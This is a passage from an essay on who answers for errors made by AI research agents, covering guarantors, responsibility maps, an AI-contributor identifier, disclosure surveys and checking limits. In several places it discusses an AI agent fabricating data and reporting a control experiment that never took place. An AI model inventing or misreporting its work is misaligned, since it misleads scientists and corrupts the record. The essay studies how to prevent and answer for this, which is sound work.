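This account suits science, because scientists already treat honest mistakes this way. The Potsdam authors had to explain and repair the Uzbek error even though they hadn't known about it. But Kiener doesn't quite close the gap that worries other philosophers, because they are looking for someone to blame and he has found many people who owe an explanation. I expect the second laboratory to care more about the explanation, but it may have trouble getting one. The operator can refer it to the developer, who can reply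 that users should check the output. Kiener accepts that having so many people who owe an explanation is hard to deal with in practice. Scientists therefore need to know in advance who answers first.

### The person who signs

The usual candidate is the human author, acting as guarantor. Resnik and colleagues give scientists who use research agents three duties.

The first is to oversee the agent. Scientists should treat it like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback throughout the project. Resnik and colleagues anticipate the objection that this defeats the purpose of an agent that can work alone. They reply that efficiency shouldn't come at the expense of rigour or accountability, though they allow that some routine work, such as carbon dating, may become highly automated. If anything, an agent needs closer checking than a student,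 because a supervisor can count on a student to remember the experiment and to fear being caught inventing it.

The second duty is to disclose what the agent did. Resnik and colleagues want authors to report substantial and deliberate uses, including whether the agent designed or ran the experiments, and to name the system and version. Readers need this to judge or repeat the work, and investigators need it if something goes wrong.

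The third duty is to remain accountable after publication. Authors should answer questions from colleagues and the public, share data and code, correct or retract the paper if necessary, and respond to allegations of misconduct, including those about data that the agent fabricated. An operator who hasn't kept a log of the agent's work will struggle to do this, even if she is willing.

Thirty-six early-career geoscientists made a similar demand in *The Human Guarantee*, an open letter published in November 2026 (Zaccagnino, Agrawal et al., 2026). They call for critical human oversight of research and human accountability for its claims, whether or not AI helped to produce them. Mistakes in their field can affect how civil protection agencies prepare for disasters. They worry most that AI produces plausible results faster than people can check them.

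The letter gives a good example of what a guarantor might check. Seismologists use software to find the moment when an earthquake's waves reach each measuring station. If they assume that it works, they may overlook false detections and missed earthquakes. Zaccagnino and colleagues recommend testing whether nearby stations agree, comparing the results with catalogues that people have reviewed, and looking at some of the recordings in which the software found nothing. These checks don't require anyone to reread every recording. Zaccagnino and colleagues also say that authorship is a promise that someone used a defensible procedure and was honest about the uncertainty, and that it can't guarantee that every conclusion will remain correct.

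### The developer and the operator

A guarantor may be answering for faults that someone else could more easily have prevented. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that holding the scientist who presses the final button responsible for everything is too simple, because model developers, suppliers of data and tools, laboratories, universities, funders and publishers all play a part. It argues that each party's responsibility should depend on how much they controlled, what they knew or could have foreseen, whether they could have prevented the harm, and their formal duties. It proposes that every autonomous research system should have a "responsibility map" that sets this out.

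For the cell experiment, such a map might look like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves for all its users | A general tendency to report experiments that never took place |
| Operator | The agent's task, its log and the published claim | Publishing a control that nobody had checked |
| Supplier of the laboratory software | How the robots record each run | Missing or false records |
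| University | Training and rules for using agents | Letting staff run agents without logs |
| Journal | What authors must submit | Not asking for the raw readings |

The developer's entry matters because a developer that collected reports from thousands of laboratories could notice a pattern of invented controls, warn other laboratories and change the model, which no guarantor could do. A single laboratory might see one invented control and take it for a rare accident.

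But a developer is harder to hold to account. *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum", in which the actor has to explain its conduct and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. Authors face several forums, including their journal, their university and their colleagues. A journal has little power over a developer that didn't submit the paper. Universities have more, because they are customers. They could refuse to buy a research agent unless the developer agreed to investigate reported fabrications and publish what it found.

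*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) takes a more relaxed view, arguing that most questions of liability will fit current practice because agents will work under supervision within established institutions. It excludes research on human subjects, which it expects human experts will always lead. The argument seems right for a laboratory whose staff keep good records, and the paper itself calls the ability to retrace decisions key to accountability. It is less reassuring about someone who runs an agent at home and uploads the results.

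An agent can test hundreds of hypotheses, and its operator may be tempted to publish only the one that worked. Bisht and colleagues want AI scientists to register every hypothesis in a public repository before running any simulation or automated laboratory test. They point out that this is easier for software than for people, because registration could be an automatic step in the experiment. An operator who left out that step would have done so deliberately. The repository would let critics ask the operator about any tests the paper leaves out, though it wouldn't show who was responsible for an error.

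### An identifier that leads to a person

To question an operator, readers must first find one. They couldn't have told from Rachel So's profile on Google Scholar that she was an AI system, let alone who ran her. Two of the three researchers behind that experiment have since proposed a remedy. Vidal and Monperrus (2026), in *AICID*, describe an identifier for AI contributors, modelled on ORCID, which gives researchers a permanent 16-digit number. It would work as follows:

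1. The operator logs in to the AICID registry with their own ORCID account and registers the AI system.
2. The registry issues a permanent identifier and creates a public page. The page gives the system's name and type, the underlying model and version, the date of registration, the operator, and the system's papers, datasets and software.
3. When the operator submits a paper, the journal asks for the identifier, looks it up and stores it with the paper. A journal that bans AI authors can reject the submission at this point.
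4. The journal adds the identifier to the paper's public metadata, so that databases can show that the contributor isn't a person.
5. If someone later finds fabricated data, they follow the identifier to the registry page and from there to the operator.

Vidal and Monperrus have built a prototype, and they want a nonprofit organisation to run the registry. The system doesn't require journals to accept AI authors. A journal that lists a research agent only as a tool could use the same record.

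The main weakness of an identifier for AI systems is that people with something to hide needn't register. Vidal and Monperrus cite a case in which an AI-generated article appeared under the name of a real researcher, Diomidis Spinellis, without his knowledge. An identifier would not have stopped that. ORCID accounts are also fairly weak proof of identity, because an email address can be enough to open one.

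The operator also decides when an updated system needs a new identifier. A dishonest operator could assign one to separate an agent from its bad record, but both identifiers would lead to the same person, so readers could still add up the retractions. The proposal's best feature may be that it doesn't need to settle whether an updated agent is still the same agent, because the record that matters belongs to the operator. Zaccagnino and colleagues caution that identifiers in general don't show that the science is valid.

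### Do authors say when they have used AI?

Resnik and colleagues see an emerging consensus that authors should disclose their use of AI, but little agreement on which uses to disclose, in how much detail, or where in the paper. Disclosure rules are still spreading. De Bie (2026) reports in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* that Springer has told the editors of at least one mathematics journal it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

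Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, wanted to know how many authors already include such statements. He opened all 152 new papers in classical analysis or representation theory that appeared on the preprint server arXiv from 14 to 18 September 2026.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No use of AI | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
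| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

Not all of the 85 papers without a statement break a rule, and some of their authors may not have used AI. But few authors say when they haven't used it, so readers can't tell what a missing statement means. Even if every statement is accurate, the share of papers with AI-assisted mathematics could be anywhere from 35% to 91%. De Bie therefore asks authors to disclose when they haven't used AI. He wrote to all the authors, about 300 people, and had received 33 replies when he published the results. Several promised to add a statement, and some refused on principle to name the model they had used.

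Even a strict rule achieves little if nobody enforces it. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that required authors to disclose AI use. His *On AI Disclosures* (2026) reports that the conference received about 50% more submissions than expected, and that at least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. Experts gave one of these papers good scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. The people who submitted another admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether an AI-generated paper could get past the referees, and planned to train their system on the referees' comments.

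Kretschmer writes that the conference's rule was too vague and that authors who broke it rarely faced any discipline. Few of the honest authors gave enough detail to help a reviewer. He still wants mandatory disclosure, with much more detailed rules. Enago's *The Next Integrity Crisis Will Be Ambiguity in Chain of Custody* suggests collecting the information in structured fields at submission, as journals do with ORCID numbers, so that it doesn't depend on authors remembering to write a sentence. Enago sells services to authors and publishers, but the advice is sensible. The fields should cover who checked the AI system's output, and how, because a guarantor has to know that.

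### Which faults deserve punishment?

Brandon Yates, a composer, published a paper on theoretical physics in 2026 without declaring that he had used AI, and critics noticed. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms* (Yates, 2026), he explains that, as an outsider, he didn't know the rule. The journal's submission form had no field for AI use, and the publisher's policy was on another site, at least three pages away from the submission guidelines. By his account, the dispute had nothing to do with whether the paper was correct.

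Grouping Yates with the authors who never read their submission to SODA would be unreasonable. The publisher Frontiers similarly uses the subtitle of *AI in research* (2026) to urge people to stop treating every AI-related issue as misconduct. Times Higher Education's *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety* proposes that editors ask what intellectual work the author remains accountable for, instead of whether the author used AI.

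*Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* defends a stricter view. If researchers used AI to find a gap in the literature or analyse their data, readers need to know exactly how, just as they need to know how a team made a new superconducting material. Anyone who hides this misrepresents the research. The argument is strong for ideas and data but much weaker for prose. Hosseini and colleagues think authors should be free to decide whether to disclose help with writing. Yates objects to AI declarations because he thinks they give AI companies free advertising. He may be right, but readers who want to repeat an analysis still need the name of the model.

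Editors can often learn more by asking for evidence of the work than by trying to detect AI. *AI makes papers easier to write* (China Youth Daily, 2026) describes a student whose thesis a detector rated 70% likely to be AI-generated. The student asked which sentences were AI's and what the proof was, but the tool provided neither. Wu Di, an editor at the Chinese journal *Bulletin of Science and Technology*, uses such scores only as a reason to look more closely. He then asks authors for their raw data, images, code and an account of how they used AI. Someone who did the work, or supervised it properly, should be able to provide these. Gao Yandong, a policy researcher interviewed for the same article, says that nobody should face sanctions without sufficient evidence and a chance to explain.

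Some journals and conferences punish undisclosed or forbidden AI use. ICML rejected 497 papers because reviewers broke its rules on AI use, and under COPE's guidelines, editors should retract a paper with undisclosed AI involvement if there are serious grounds for concern. Resnik and colleagues' distinction between negligence and recklessness would help decide how severe a penalty should be. An author who checked the agent's data carefully but missed one false reading should have to correct the paper. An author who checked a few readings and skipped the rest may have been negligent, and one who published the agent's paper without reading it was reckless.

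arXiv has chosen limits that apply to everyone. Its submissions doubled in two years, and its moderators are struggling to keep up, according to Gault (2026). Since 1 October 2026 each author may submit no more than two papers a month, and arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, blames the surge mainly on AI tools (The Paper (2026), a Chinese news site, citing *Nature*). The cap doesn't seem to have reduced the total. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counted 42,000 new papers in October.

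Such limits can exclude the wrong papers. arXiv had earlier stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science because it believed that AI was writing many of them. Antoniak (2026) tested this in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* using two detection methods. AI-generated text was more common in review papers, but almost six times as many AI-generated papers were not reviews. The rule could also halve the number of papers in Computers and Society, where many of the excluded authors would have done nothing wrong.

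### Can people vouch for more than they can check?

All of this assumes that a human can answer for what an AI system produces. The main objection is that AI can write papers much faster than people can read them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a nominal human approver at the end of an automated process creates only an illusion of accountability.

Publishers are already under pressure. Yang Pingping of IOP Publishing, a British physics publisher, told a conference in October that the company's submissions had grown by 55% in three years, while the share good enough to send to reviewers had fallen from 63.5% to 44.5%. For every 100 papers it used to receive, it now receives 155. The number worth reviewing has risen only from about 64 to 69, while the number editors must turn away has more than doubled, from about 37 to 86.

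One reply is that guarantors can check samples, as the geoscientists do. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 analyses, and the operator checks 60 at random and finds no errors. At the usual 95% confidence level, more than 40 of the 1,000 could still be wrong. The operator can vouch for a low error rate, but not for any particular analysis she hasn't checked. This might be good enough for a catalogue of small earthquakes, but not for a study whose conclusion depends on one analysis, since her sample had only a 6% chance of including it.

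The Uzbek error was of this second kind, and a random sample of countries would probably have missed it. Hsiang's test, which left out each country in turn, checks for mistakes that would change the conclusion. AI systems can run most of it, but the guarantor has to choose the right tests and understand the results. A second AI system is a less reliable substitute for that judgment than it may seem. When Bisht and colleagues asked ten different models for new hypotheses about published biology papers, the ten answers amounted to only 3.1 distinct ideas, compared with 2.6 from asking one model ten times. The experiment didn't test error checking, but it suggests that different models often reason in similar ways.

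Another reply draws on Kiener. The lorry driver answers for an accident that no amount of checking would have prevented, so people can be answerable for more than they have checked. That is true, so the operator can't escape the other laboratory's questions by saying that she never looked at the control. But being answerable for a claim gives readers no reason to believe it. Answering also takes time. The Potsdam paper was retracted about four months after the first published critique. A researcher who used arXiv's full allowance would post 24 papers a year, and repairing just three of them, one after another at four months each, would fill the year.

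More people could share the work. The essay that the Hastings Center summarises suggests that institutions may need AI-validation specialists. *Agentic Economies* predicts that more AI-generated research will require more human experts, and leaves open whether existing rules can handle the volume more efficiently. Zaccagnino and colleagues want universities and journals to give researchers time for checking and reviewing. They also want candidates to be judged partly by whether they can explain and defend their work in conversation, an ability any good guarantor needs, with or without AI.

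The objection therefore rules out a guarantor who signs whatever the agent produces. People can still act as guarantors, but each should limit how much they sign. A cap on submissions enforces that limit crudely, because it could allow two careless papers a month and still block a careful team that has good reason to post three. Authors could instead say which parts of a paper somebody has checked and how, and openly leave the rest without a guarantee, as Anthropic did when it labelled its 3-SAT proof as only partly understood by humans.
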